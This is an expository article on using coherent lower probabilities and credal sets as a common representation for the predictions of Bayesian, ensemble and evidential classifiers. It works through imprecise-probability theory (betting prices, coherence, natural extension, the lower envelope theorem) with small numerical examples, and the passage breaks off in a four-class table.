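# Coherent lower probabilities as a common representation for Bayesian, ensemble and evidential predictions

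## How uncertainty-aware classifiers state their predictions

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one class from a fixed list. Most modern classifiers are neural networks that output a probability for every class. The network learns these probabilities from a finite set of training examples, so they can be wrong. For example, a network trained only on animals will still divide its probability among animals when shown a car. An uncertainty-aware classifier therefore also reports some indication of how reliable its probabilities are.

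Some uncertainty-aware classifiers output several probability vectors for the same input, and others output a distribution over such vectors. These different forms make it hard to tell which of two models represents its uncertainty better. A coherent lower probability is one candidate for a common form. It gives every set of classes, for example "cat or dog", a lower bound on its probability, and all the bounds are consistent with one another. The idea comes from the theory of imprecise probability, a branch of statistics that uses bounds and sets of distributions when the evidence does not determine a single distribution.

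### A prediction as a point in a triangle

If the classes are cat, dog and fox, a prediction is three non-negative numbers that sum to one, such as (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). Any two of the numbers determine the third, so each prediction can be drawn as a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty in one class, so (1, 0, 0) is the cat corner. The midpoint of the side between cat and dog is (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the centre of the triangle gives each class one third. If the triangle is equilateral with height one, the probability of a class is the distance from the point to the side opposite that class's corner. The prediction (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) is therefore 0.7 from the dog–fox side and nearest the cat corner.

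This triangle is the probability simplex for three classes. The simplex is a line segment for two classes and a tetrahedron for four. An event is any set of classes, and its probability is the sum of the probabilities of its members, so "cat or dog" has probability 0.9 in the example.

A point in the triangle can express doubt about the class, but not about where the point itself should be. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, separate the two with a pair of questions that have the same possible answers. The first is whether a tossed coin will show head or tail. Even the best model can only offer probabilities because the outcome is random, and this is called aleatoric uncertainty. The second is whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may be just as unsure, but a dictionary would tell them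 it means head. This uncertainty is epistemic, meaning it comes from lack of knowledge and more data could reduce it. A single probability vector is (0.5, 0.5) in both cases, so it can't distinguish them.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman borrow an example from Meelis Kull and Peter Flach, in which a weather forecaster may be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or may put it at 20% but be very unsure of that figure for lack of data. The boundary between irreducible randomness and uncertainty from lack of knowledge depends on how one sets up the problem. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes that overlap when the learner has one measurement per example but separate cleanly when it has two, so the apparent randomness in that case came from a missing measurement.

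### What each type of model emits

A standard network has one setting of its weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts, and gives one probability vector per input. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over weight settings, called the posterior, which reflects prior assumptions and the fit to the training data. Computing with the full posterior of a large network is infeasible, so practitioners sample weight settings and run the input through the network once for each. Each run yields one probability vector, so a hundred samples give a hundred points in the triangle.

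Deep ensembles produce a similar output more simply. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) trains several copies of the same network independently, each with different random starting weights and a different random ordering of the training data. The recommended default is five networks, each trained on the whole training set. Performance got worse when each network was instead given its own random resample of the data, a common practice with other kinds of ensemble; such a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. For one input, a default ensemble gives five points, one from each network.

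An evidential model runs a single network once and outputs one positive number per class. These numbers are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over the simplex. *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, 2018) treats each parameter minus one as the amount of the network's evidence for that class. The proportions between the parameters determine the distribution's average, and their sum, the Dirichlet strength, determines how tightly the distribution is concentrated around it. For example, parameters (7, 2, 1) and (70, 20, 10) both give an average of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), but the second distribution is much narrower. With no evidence, every parameter is one and the distribution is uniform over the simplex.

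*Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2018) treats the probability vectors from an ensemble or from posterior samples as draws from an implicit distribution over the simplex. A Dirichlet network outputs such a distribution explicitly. In this account, the distribution should have a narrow peak at a corner for a confident prediction and a narrow peak at the centre for a familiar input whose classes truly overlap. It should be flat for an input unlike anything in training. A distribution over probability vectors is called a second-order distribution. All three model types supply one, ensembles and Bayesian models as a finite sample and Dirichlet networks as a formula. A member prediction is a probability vector from a single ensemble network, posterior weight sample or Dirichlet draw.

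### What averaging discards

Practitioners usually average the predictions of an ensemble's members into one final vector. Suppose two ensembles each have two networks and must choose between two classes. In ensemble A, the members predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). In ensemble B, both predict (0.5, 0.5). Both ensembles average to (0.5, 0.5), so the final vector doesn't show that A's members contradict each other while B's agree that the two classes are equally likely.

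The difference is usually measured using Shannon entropy, which is how unpredictable a draw from a distribution is, in bits. A certain outcome has an entropy of zero, and a fair coin has an entropy of one. Mutual information is the entropy of the averaged vector minus the average entropy of the members. Jeevankumar, Sultana and colleagues (2026) work through this pair of ensembles in *Credal Wrapper for Uncertainty Modelling in Sparse Geological Data*. The average has an entropy of 1 bit in both ensembles, while each member has an entropy of 0.47 bits in A and 1 bit in B, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits for A and zero for B. This calculation requires the separate members, so it has to be done before averaging. According to *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019), a single network trained to imitate only an ensemble's average loses the ensemble's diversity, and with it any way to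 separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

This loss arguably matters very little if a system must name a class immediately. Hüllermeier and Waegeman report that Bayesians often defend a single distribution on this ground, since the source of the uncertainty does not change the best forced choice. The case for keeping the members rests on systems that have other options, such as declining to answer or asking for more data. More training examples could resolve the disagreement in ensemble A, but they would not reduce the uncertainty in B if B is right.

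The evidence that this holds in practice is mixed. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, a software package with a benchmark, tested active learning, in which a model chooses the examples that people should label next. Epistemic uncertainty should be especially useful for this task. But on two tabular datasets, choosing by total uncertainty consistently beat choosing by epistemic uncertainty, and no method beat a single ordinary network that chose the examples where its two most probable classes were closest in probability. Hofman and colleagues reasonably caution that the problem may be the estimates of epistemic uncertainty rather than the principle of choosing by it, but the results still show that keeping the members doesn't guarantee using them well.

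### Why the usual numbers do not compare

Accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the most probable class is correct. It applies to every classifier once its prediction is a single probability vector. It uses only the most probable class, so a prediction of (0.51, 0.49) counts the same as (0.99, 0.01), and ensembles A and B would score alike.

Mutual information reflects disagreement between members, but its scale depends on how many members there are. It is always zero for a standard network, which outputs only one probability vector. With several members, it is at most the logarithm of their number, so an ensemble of five cannot exceed 2.32 bits however many classes there are, while a Bayesian network with 100 weight samples could in principle reach 6.64 bits on a problem with 100 classes.

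For ensembles, many researchers report variance instead. Manchingal (2025), in the doctoral thesis *Epistemic Deep Learning*, says that using mutual information for Bayesian models and variance for ensembles hinders systematic comparison. Part of the problem is only labelling. The appendix to *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions* (Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues, 2025) defines the "predictive variance" of an ensemble as the entropy of the average minus the average entropy of the members, which is the formula for mutual information. Other measures really are variances. One of the measures compared in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sums the variance of the members' probabilities over the classes. For ensemble A this sum is 0.32, while the mutual information for the same two vectors is 0.53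 bits. Both figures are correct, but comparing one model's variance with another's mutual information does not show which model is more uncertain.

Dirichlet strength has no upper limit, and high values mean low uncertainty. Sensoy and colleagues convert it to an uncertainty between zero and one by dividing the number of classes by the strength, so the result depends on the number of classes. A strength of 20 gives 0.15 with three classes and 0.5 with ten. The strength also depends on how the network is trained. Their loss function includes a penalty that pushes evidence for the wrong classes towards zero, phased in over the first ten passes through the data. Weighting that penalty differently could produce different strengths for the same examples. There is also reason to doubt that the evidence tracks what the network has learned. In the benchmark by Hofman and colleagues, both evidential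 models did worse than a single ordinary network at identifying images they were likely to misclassify, and they were among the weakest at recognising images from unfamiliar datasets.

A common representation can put the spreads of different classifiers' predictions on one scale, but those spreads still have different causes. In a Bayesian neural network, the spread reflects the posterior, and so depends on the prior and the approximation that produced the samples. In an ensemble, it reflects chance differences in training. Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, argue that disagreement between networks with different random starts mainly measures sensitivity to those starts, and they train ensemble members under different assumptions about how far the test data may depart from the training data.

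It also cannot recover information that the members' predictions don't contain. Jeevankumar and colleagues note that the literature uses "epistemic uncertainty" for two quantities. One is the spread of a model's predictions when it is retrained on new data of the same kind. The other is its reducible error, which they measure as the squared distance between the predicted vector and the true one, averaged over training sets. If the truth is (0.5, 0.5), each member of ensemble A is at a squared distance of 0.32 from it, and all of that error appears as disagreement between the members. If both members of an ensemble C predict (0.9, 0.1), each is also at a squared distance of 0.32 from the truth, but the spread is zero.

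Their example of a case like C is a drilling survey that never samples the barren granite beside an ore body, so every ensemble member extends the ore into the granite in the same way. In one simulated landscape with 300 drill holes, the two quantities ranked locations similarly but far from identically, with a rank correlation of 0.76. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models, splitting the average member's epistemic loss into a visible part, the spread, and an invisible part that remains in the ensemble as a whole. Every representation built from member predictions, including credal sets, misses the invisible part.

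### From many vectors to one set

A credal set is a closed convex set of probability vectors, all treated as admissible. Convex means that the set contains every weighted average of its members, so in the triangle it is a region without dents or holes. For ensemble A, the natural choice is the line segment between (0.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.1), which allows the first class any probability from 0.1 to 0.9. For ensemble B, the set is the single point (0.5, 0.5), and a standard network also gives a single point. The whole triangle represents total ignorance.

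Total ignorance in this sense differs from a flat Dirichlet distribution, which treats all regions of equal area as equally probable. That is already a definite opinion, and it averages to the centre of the triangle. A credal set only separates the vectors considered possible from the rest, which its defenders see as a more honest way to represent missing knowledge. However, the set does not record where the members clustered, so ninety-nine members at one end of the line and one at the other give the same set as fifty at each end. Wang, Wang and colleagues observe that many researchers consider the two approaches incomparable because they differ in meaning, in assumptions and in how their users evaluate them.

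Representing uncertainty with sets of probability distributions is much older than deep learning. The philosopher Isaac Levi's *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980) represented a rational person's beliefs as a convex set of distributions when the evidence does not justify choosing one. Peter Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) built a general theory of inference on lower and upper bounds and required them to be coherent, which rules out bounds that conflict with one another. In machine learning, the approach first appeared in robust Bayesian classifiers, which replace the single prior with a set of priors and update each one on the data to get a set of posteriors. Marco Zaffalon's naive credal classifier (2002) is one example.

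Manchingal and colleagues (2025) apply credal sets to networks that others have already designed and trained. They take the member predictions before averaging, find the lowest probability that any of them gives to each event, and use these lower bounds to define a credal set. They then score the set by its distance from the true class and by its size. For each input, their experiments used 100 prediction vectors from a Bayesian network, 100 from an evidential network and 15 from an ensemble.

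Whether evidential models belong in such a scheme is open to dispute. Wang, Wang and colleagues left Dirichlet models out of their comparison, arguing that there is no principled way to translate systematically between them and the other representations. Manchingal and colleagues avoid this problem by sampling from the Dirichlet distribution, so the resulting set depends on how many vectors they draw.

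## What coherence requires of a lower probability

A lower probability assigns a number to every event. Even a three-class problem has seven non-empty events, and it is easy to give them numbers that contradict one another. In his 1991 book, Walley finds such conflicts by treating each number as a price for a bet on the event.

### Bounds as prices

Bruno de Finetti, whose work Walley built on, defined a person's probability for an event as the single price at which that person would either buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the event occurs and nothing otherwise. In an example from *Dutch Book Arguments and Imprecise Probabilities* (Bradley, 2012), an urn holds 100 marbles, 30 of them red and the rest yellow, and a reasonable person should pay anything up to 0.7 for a ticket on yellow. If the other 70 marbles are instead yellow or blue in an unknown mixture, a cautious buyer pays nothing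 for the ticket because there may be no yellow marbles, and a cautious seller asks for 0.7 because there may be 70.

Walley therefore allows two prices. The lower probability of an event is the highest price an agent will pay for the ticket, and the upper probability is the lowest price at which the agent will sell it. At prices in between, the agent may do neither. The two prices are 0 and 0.7 for yellow, and both are 0.3 for red. Under the more precise definition in Miranda's *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions* (2008), the agent commits to buying at every price below the lower probability but may or may not buy at exactly that price.

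The selling price for one event fixes the buying price for its complement. An agent who sells a ticket on A for 0.7 gains 0.7 if A fails and loses 0.3 if A occurs. Buying a ticket on "not A" for 0.3 has exactly the same result. So if L is the lower probability and U the upper probability,

U(A) = 1 − L(not A).

U is called the conjugate of L. Each determines the other, so the theory can work with lower probabilities alone.

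Miranda lists three assumptions behind reading a lower probability as a price. The agent refuses any deal that loses whatever happens, accepts any deal that pays more in every outcome than one it already accepts, and accepts together, in any positive quantities, deals it accepts separately. Payments are in units of value, so twice as many units are worth twice as much to the agent.

### Bounds that guarantee a loss

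Suppose the classes are a, b and c, and an agent sets lower probabilities of 0.6 on a and 0.5 on b. The agent will then pay a total of 1.1 for two tickets, one that returns 1 if the true class is a and one that returns 1 if it is b. Only one class can be true, so the agent gets back at most 1 and loses at least 0.1. A lower probability avoids sure loss if no collection of tickets bought at its prices guarantees a loss. The two bounds also conflict without any betting, because a distribution that satisfied both would give a and b a total probability of at least 1.1.

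Sometimes lower probabilities conflict only when three of them are combined. Suppose the possible classes are a, b and c, and the events "a or b", "b or c" and "a or c" each have lower probability 0.7, while each single class has lower probability 0. If each bound is the price of a ticket that pays 1 when its event occurs, any two of the 0.7 tickets cost 1.4 and return 2 if the class they share is the true one. All three cost 2.1 but always return 2, because the true class belongs to exactly two of the events, so the buyer is certain to lose 0.1.

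These numbers satisfy the conditions often used to define a lower probability. Manchingal and colleagues define it as a function that is 0 for the empty event, 1 for the full set of classes, and never lower for an event than for any of its subsets. *Uncertainty measures* (Cuzzolin, 2021), a survey, instead requires that the bound on "A or B" be at least the sum of the bounds on A and B when the two events do not overlap. The example satisfies both definitions, and each work adds the stronger requirements separately.

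The full test covers every finite list of events A₁, …, Aₙ, with repeats allowed:

the largest number of listed events that any one class belongs to ≥ L(A₁) + … + L(Aₙ).

The left side is the most the tickets can return, and the right side is their total price. A lower probability meets this condition exactly when at least one probability distribution satisfies all its bounds.

### Bounds that stop short of what they imply

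Now suppose the lower probability is 0.25 on each of a, b and "a or b". These bounds avoid sure loss, because the distribution (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) satisfies all three. They are incoherent, however, because the agent will pay 0.5 for a ticket on a and a ticket on b together, but at most 0.25 for a single ticket on "a or b", which has the same payoff.

Manchingal and colleagues illustrate incoherence with the same three numbers, but in a problem with only two classes, 0 and 1. The event "0 or 1" then includes every class, so their own definition requires its bound to be 1, and 0.25 is wrong whatever the other two numbers are. With a third class, 0.25 is a valid bound for the event on its own and conflicts only with the other two numbers.

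Coherence requires that no combination of the agent's purchases could justify a higher price than the agent has stated. For events A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ and any whole number m ≥ 0, the condition is

max over classes of [number of A₁, …, Aₙ that contain the class − m if A₀ contains it] ≥ L(A₁) + … + L(Aₙ) − m·L(A₀).

In the example, A₁ is a, A₂ is b, A₀ is "a or b" and m is 1. The bracket is 0 for every class, while the right side is 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.25, so the condition fails. Setting m to 0 gives the test for sure loss, so every coherent lower probability also avoids sure loss.

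### The core and natural extension

The core of a lower probability is the set of all distributions that satisfy its bound on every event. With bounds of 0.25 on a and on b, the core is a triangle with corners (0.75, 0.25, 0), (0.25, 0.75, 0) and (0.25, 0.25, 0.5). The probability of "a or b" is smallest at the third corner, where it is 0.5, so no distribution in the core attains the stated bound of 0.25.

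Coherence can therefore be defined without prices. A lower probability L is coherent if, for every event A, L(A) is the minimum of p(A) over all distributions p in its core. The corresponding upper probability U(A) is the maximum.

A procedure called natural extension repairs bounds that avoid sure loss but are incoherent. It replaces each bound with the smallest probability that any distribution in the core gives the event. It also supplies bounds for events that the agent never assessed.

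| Event | Stated lower bound | Natural extension | Upper probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| b | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| c | none | 0 | 0.5 |
| a or b | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| a or c | none | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| b or c | none | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Natural extension gives the smallest coherent bounds that are at least as high as the stated ones. It leaves the core unchanged because the stated bounds already implied the new ones. Any higher bound would require an opinion that the agent has not given.

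The repair is impossible for bounds that incur a sure loss, because their core is empty and so there is nothing to take a minimum over. In Miranda's price formula, the natural extension is then infinite for every gamble. An agent who accepts a loss of 0.1 on one pair of tickets must, by the assumption about combining deals, accept a loss of 100 on a thousand pairs, and larger losses on more pairs. Any purchase that loses less than an accepted loss is a better deal, so the agent must accept every purchase, whatever its price.

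De Vos, de Cooman and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Dealing with Uncertainty in Quantum Mechanics*, compare this kind of inference to deduction in logic. A coherent model corresponds to a consistent set of propositions that contains all its consequences. A single probability distribution corresponds to a complete set, which settles every question, so nothing can be added without contradiction. On this view, requiring a single distribution in every case is like requiring every theory to be complete.

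### The lower envelope theorem

The lower envelope of a set of distributions gives each event the smallest probability that any distribution in the set gives it, or the greatest lower bound of those probabilities if the set is infinite. The theorem is that a lower probability is coherent if and only if it is the lower envelope of some non-empty set of distributions. The "only if" direction follows immediately from the definition above, because a coherent lower probability is the lower envelope of its own core.

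The other direction is the useful one for classifiers and has a short proof. Let S be any non-empty set of distributions and L its lower envelope.

1. Every p in S satisfies p(A) ≥ L(A) for every event A, so S lies inside the core of L.
2. The minimum of p(A) over the core is therefore no greater than the lower bound over S, which is L(A).
3. By definition, no distribution in the core gives A less than L(A). The minimum over the core is therefore exactly L(A), and some distribution attains it because the core is closed and bounded.

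L also passes the price test. For any A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ and m, let p be a distribution in the core with p(A₀) = L(A₀). Under p, the average of the bracket in the price test is p(A₁) + … + p(Aₙ) − m·p(A₀), which is at least L(A₁) + … + L(Aₙ) − m·L(A₀). The largest value of the bracket cannot be below its average, so the condition holds. The converse is harder to prove. The proof uses a standard result about convex sets to show that if no distribution in the core attains one of the bounds, some combination of tickets fails the test.

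The proof assumes only that S is not empty, so S can contain many or few distributions, and they can be accurate or badly wrong. The event-by-event minimum over an ensemble's member predictions is therefore always coherent, and its coherence is not evidence that the networks predict accurately.

The theorem also helps to show which ways of combining lower probabilities preserve coherence. The event-by-event minimum and the average of two coherent lower probabilities are both coherent, but the maximum may not be. If one model gives two classes the probabilities (0.6, 0.4) and another gives (0.4, 0.6), the maximum puts 0.6 on each class, so tickets on both cost 1.2 and return 1.

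### Why expectations say more than events

Different sets of distributions can have the same lower envelope on events, so the envelope may lose information. Walley (1999), in *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability*, shows this with a football match. Someone judges that the home team is no more likely to win than not, that a win is at least as probable as a draw, and that a draw is at least as probable as a loss. The distributions that satisfy these judgements form a triangle. One corner splits the probability evenly between a win and a draw, another gives a win one half and the other two results a quarter each, and the third makes all three results equally probable.

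The lower and upper probabilities from this triangle are 1/3 and 1/2 for a win, 1/4 and 1/2 for a draw, and 0 and 1/3 for a loss. They are coherent, since they come from a set of distributions. But their core is a larger region with five corners. One of the two new corners is (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) for win, draw and loss, which makes a draw more probable than a win. The second judgement is lost because it compares two events, and bounds on single events can't express that comparison.

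To recover it, one needs to price more than tickets. A gamble assigns a payoff, positive or negative, to each outcome, and a ticket on an event is the special case that pays 1 if the event occurs and 0 otherwise. The lower expectation of a gamble, which Walley calls a lower prevision, is its smallest average payoff under any distribution in the set. It is also the most the agent will pay for the gamble. Consider the gamble that pays 1 for a win, −1 for a draw and 0 for a loss. Its lower expectation is 0 under the original triangle, which means that a win is at least as probable as a draw. Under the larger core, its lower expectation is −1/6.

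The difference affects later inferences. If a reporter reveals that the team did not lose, the lower probability of a win becomes 1/2 under the original triangle and 2/5 under the larger core. Similarly, every member of a classifier ensemble may rank cat above dog, while the core of the ensemble's event bounds contains distributions that rank dog above cat.

For a single distribution, the probabilities of the classes determine every expectation. For sets of distributions, the lower expectations of all gambles correspond one-to-one with closed convex sets. Walley points out that requiring convexity doesn't affect preferences between gambles, because a set and its convex hull have the same lower expectations.

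Coherence is also easier to check for gambles than for events. If an agent puts a price on every gamble, the prices are coherent exactly when they satisfy three rules. The price of a gamble is at least its worst payoff. Multiplying the payoffs by a positive factor multiplies the price by the same factor. The price of two gambles together is at least the sum of their separate prices. The earlier example of three pairs at 0.7 breaks these rules, although it satisfies the similar-looking conditions on events. The three tickets together pay 2 in every outcome, so the rules fix their combined price at 2, but the third rule also requires it to be at least 2.1.

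Natural extension works for gambles in the same way as for events. In Miranda's running example, Jack, a television contestant, will draw a green, red or black ball from an urn. He will pay up to 4,000 euros for a prize worth 0, 5,000 or 9,000 euros if the ball is green, red or black respectively, and up to 5,000 for a second prize worth 10,000, 5,000 or 0. The host then offers a new prize worth 2,000, 3,000 or 4,000. A one-fifth share of the first prize costs 800 euros and changes Jack's wealth by −800, 200 or 1,000. Buying the new prize for 2,800 changes it by −800, 200 or 1,200, which is never worse. Jack should therefore be willing to pay up to 2,800, and no combination of the two stated prices justifies a higher price.

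The drawback of lower expectations is that they must cover infinitely many gambles, whereas bounds on events form a finite list, with 2ᴷ entries for K classes. Škulj (2018), in *Errors bounds for finite approximations of coherent lower previsions*, notes that a general lower prevision has no compact description even with finitely many outcomes. The best available description is a list of the corners of its credal set, which is often very long. Event bounds are therefore a common approximation. Škulj warns that the error can be substantial and gives a method for calculating its largest possible size.

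### Objections to the betting reading

Some critics dispute the assumption that deals acceptable separately are acceptable together. Frederic Schick, in *Dutch Bookies and Money Pumps* (1986), argues that a person may value a second bet differently after taking the first. Without the assumption, the bounds of 0.6 and 0.5 no longer guarantee a loss. The usual reply is to keep the stakes small. Miranda's contestant has already won 50,000 euros, so the value of further money is roughly proportional to its amount. Walley's book handles this more cleanly by paying in tickets for a lottery with one prize, so that each extra ticket adds the same chance of winning. These replies work well for small bets on classes, but Miranda still lists the linear scale of value among the theory's open problems.

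Another objection is that the threat of a sure loss supports only half of the theory, since the incoherent agent with three bounds of 0.25 cannot be made to lose. The best account of what is wrong with that agent goes back to Frank Ramsey's essay *Truth and Probability* (1926): the agent's choices depend on how someone describes the options. One ticket on "a or b" is the same bet as two tickets on a and b, yet the agent has given them different prices. This inconsistency seems to me a stronger basis for coherence than the threat of a loss, since it exists even if nobody ever offers the bets.

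Adam Elga's *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010) argues that a rational agent needs a single price for a bet, with no gap between buying and selling prices. Suppose bet A loses 10 dollars if a hypothesis H is true and wins 15 otherwise, while bet B wins 15 if H is true and loses 10 otherwise. Taking both bets gains 5 dollars whether or not H is true. If an agent's lower and upper probabilities for H are 0.1 and 0.8, the lower expectation is −5 dollars for bet A and −7.50 for bet B. The agent may therefore refuse each bet in turn and miss the certain gain.

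Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele reply, in *Should Subjective Probabilities Be Sharp?* (2014), that Elga assumes too much about what rationality requires. Coherence gives the right answer when the agent considers the bets together, because the package pays 5 in every outcome and so has a lower expectation of 5. The agent goes wrong only by judging each offer in isolation. Elga's argument therefore challenges us to say how an agent with two prices should act over a series of choices, but it does not show that the bounds are inconsistent.

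For classifiers, the most pressing objection to the betting interpretation is that a system can have beliefs without betting prices. Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek, in *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007), imagine a monk who has beliefs of varying strength but no preferences, and so no prices. A neural network has no prices either. Quaeghebeur, de Cooman and Hermans (2012), in *Accept & Reject Statement-Based Uncertainty Models*, answer that the mathematics does not require the "agent" to be a person, so it can be an algorithm that turns observations into assessments. The definition of coherence through the core supports this answer, because it involves only distributions and bounds.

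Without prices, the set of distributions needs another interpretation. Luis Pericchi and Walley offered two in *Robust Bayesian Credible Intervals and Prior Ignorance* (1991), and Pericchi restates them in *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness* (1998). On the sensitivity reading, each distribution in the set is a reasonable candidate, and the set represents doubt about which one to use. On the collective reading, only the set as a whole has to be reasonable. Pericchi illustrates the collective reading with an unknown position on a line, using the set of all bell-like curves of one fixed shape and width, centred anywhere on the line. A curve centred a million miles away would be an absurd opinion on its own, but the whole set expresses ignorance about the position well.

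The sensitivity reading suits an ensemble, since each network is a plausible model of the same data. It suits the core of the ensemble's event bounds less well, because the core can contain distributions that are neither a network's prediction nor an average of the networks' predictions. Similarly, the distribution (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) in Walley's football example satisfies every bound on events but contradicts one of the judgements that the bounds came from.

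## From posterior samples and ensemble members to a lower probability

An ensemble or a set of posterior samples gives several probability vectors for the same input. Manchingal and colleagues turn these vectors into a lower probability in two steps. For a given event, they add up the probabilities of its classes within each member, which gives that member's probability for the event. They then take the smallest of these sums over the members. For members p₁, …, p_M, the bound on an event A is

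L(A) = min over m of p_m(A), where p_m(A) is the sum of p_m(k) over the classes k in A.

Doing this for every event gives the lower envelope of the member predictions, which is always coherent.

Taking the minimum is a cautious choice. According to *Nearly-Linear uncertainty measures* (2019), someone who does not know which of several distributions is the true one, perhaps because the distributions come from different experts, can prudently adopt their lower envelope. In an ensemble, the networks take the place of the experts. If any one of the networks has the right probabilities, every bound is correct.

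The bounds also hold for every weighted average of the members. If one member gives an event probability 0.3 and another gives it 0.5, any weighted average of the two gives it a probability between 0.3 and 0.5. More generally, *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (González-García, Chau and colleagues, 2026) states that an event's probability is a linear function of the distribution, so its minimum over the convex hull of the members occurs at one of them. Adding the ensemble's average as a member therefore changes none of the bounds.

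### Three members and three classes

Suppose three networks classify the same image, and their predictions for the classes a, b and c are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.3, 0.3).

| Event | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Lower probability | Upper probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| b | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| c | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
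| a or b | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| a or c | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| b or c | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The order of the two steps matters because taking the minimum for each class before adding can give a valid but unnecessarily loose bound. For "a or b", it gives 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, although every member gives the event at least 0.7. The sum is lower because it combines member 3's probability for a with member 1's probability for b.

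The lower probability of 0.3 for "b or c" limits a to at most 0.7, and the other two pairs limit b and c in the same way. The core therefore contains every vector with a between 0.4 and 0.7, b between 0.2 and 0.4, and c between 0.1 and 0.3. In the probability triangle, each limit is a line parallel to a side, and together the lines enclose a pentagon.

Three corners of the pentagon are the members' predictions. The other two are (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), where a is at its lowest and b at its highest, and (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), where b is at its lowest and c at its highest. Neither is a weighted average of the members' predictions. The pentagon covers 7% of the probability triangle, compared with 4% for the triangle formed by the members' predictions.

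The extra area contains distributions that violate comparisons on which all three networks agree. Every member gives a a probability at least 0.1 higher than b, but the corner (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) makes them equal. No member gives c a higher probability than b, but the corner (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) does. This is the same loss of information as in Walley's football example. Someone who saw only the core could conclude that the ensemble might not favor a over b.

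The factor of 1.75 is specific to these three vectors. Without member 2, the convex hull shrinks to the line segment between (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), which has no area. The core is then a parallelogram with these two points and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) as corners. It covers 4% of the probability triangle, the same area as the original three-member hull.

The gap was small when Manchingal and colleagues plotted both sets for a Bayesian network on three classes of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Their plots use many more than three predictions per image, and the core probably adds less area when there are more samples.

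### Why the hull lies in the core and the core in the interval set

A third, simpler set comes from probability intervals, which give a lower and an upper bound for each single class. This interval set contains every probability vector within those bounds. Papers on credal classifiers often call it the box credal set. For any ensemble, the convex hull lies inside the core, and the core lies inside the interval set.

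The core contains the members, as the proof of the lower envelope theorem showed, and it is convex, so it also contains their hull. The core lies inside the interval set because the intervals impose only some of the core's conditions. An upper bound on a class is equivalent to a lower bound on its complement, so intervals are lower bounds on the single classes and their complements, as Škulj (2022) describes in *Normal cones corresponding to credal sets of lower probabilities*. The core also has a lower bound for every other event.

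With two classes, all three sets are the same line segment, as Wang and colleagues note in their 2026 paper on ensembles trained under different assumptions. With three classes, the core and the interval set are still identical, because every event except the empty set and the full set of classes is a single class or the complement of one. With four or more classes, some events are neither, and the core can be smaller than the interval set.

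The core is the best approximation to the hull that a lower probability on events can give. Antonucci and Cuzzolin (2010) arrived at this result in *Credal Sets Approximation by Lower Probabilities* while working on credal networks, which are Bayesian networks (graphs of linked variables) with credal sets in place of exact probabilities. Algorithms for updating such networks mostly return only lower probabilities, from which Antonucci and Cuzzolin build the core without needing the corners of the original set. They state that no other lower probability specifies a smaller set containing the original.

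Suppose another lower probability has a core that contains all the members. Its bound on each event can't exceed the smallest probability that a member gives the event, which is the envelope's bound. Its bounds are therefore no tighter than the envelope's, and its core is at least as large.

The interval set is optimal in a narrower sense. According to Destercke, Dubois and Chojnacki (2008), in *Unifying Practical Uncertainty Representations*, the lowest and highest probabilities of each class give the tightest outer approximation that intervals alone can provide. They also give the formula for recovering event bounds from intervals. If l and u are the bounds on single classes, then

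L(A) = max(sum of l over the classes in A, 1 − sum of u over the classes not in A).

In the three-member example, the formula gives "a or b" a lower probability of 0.7, the larger of 0.4 + 0.2 and 1 − 0.3. The envelope gives the same value.

### Four classes: where intervals lose the agreement

Suppose the classes are cat, dog, fox and wolf, and an ensemble has two members. One predicts (0.5, 0, 0, 0.5), which splits the probability between cat and wolf. The other predicts (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0), which splits it between dog and fox. The members disagree completely about the species, but both give the event "cat or dog" a probability of 0.5. A user who only needs to know whether the animal is a pet therefore gets the same prediction from both members.

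The envelope retains this answer. Every single class has a lower probability of 0, and every event with three classes has 0.5. The pairs are more informative:

| Pair | Member 1 | Member 2 | Envelope | Bound from intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat or dog | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| cat or fox | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| cat or wolf | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| dog or fox | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| dog or wolf | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
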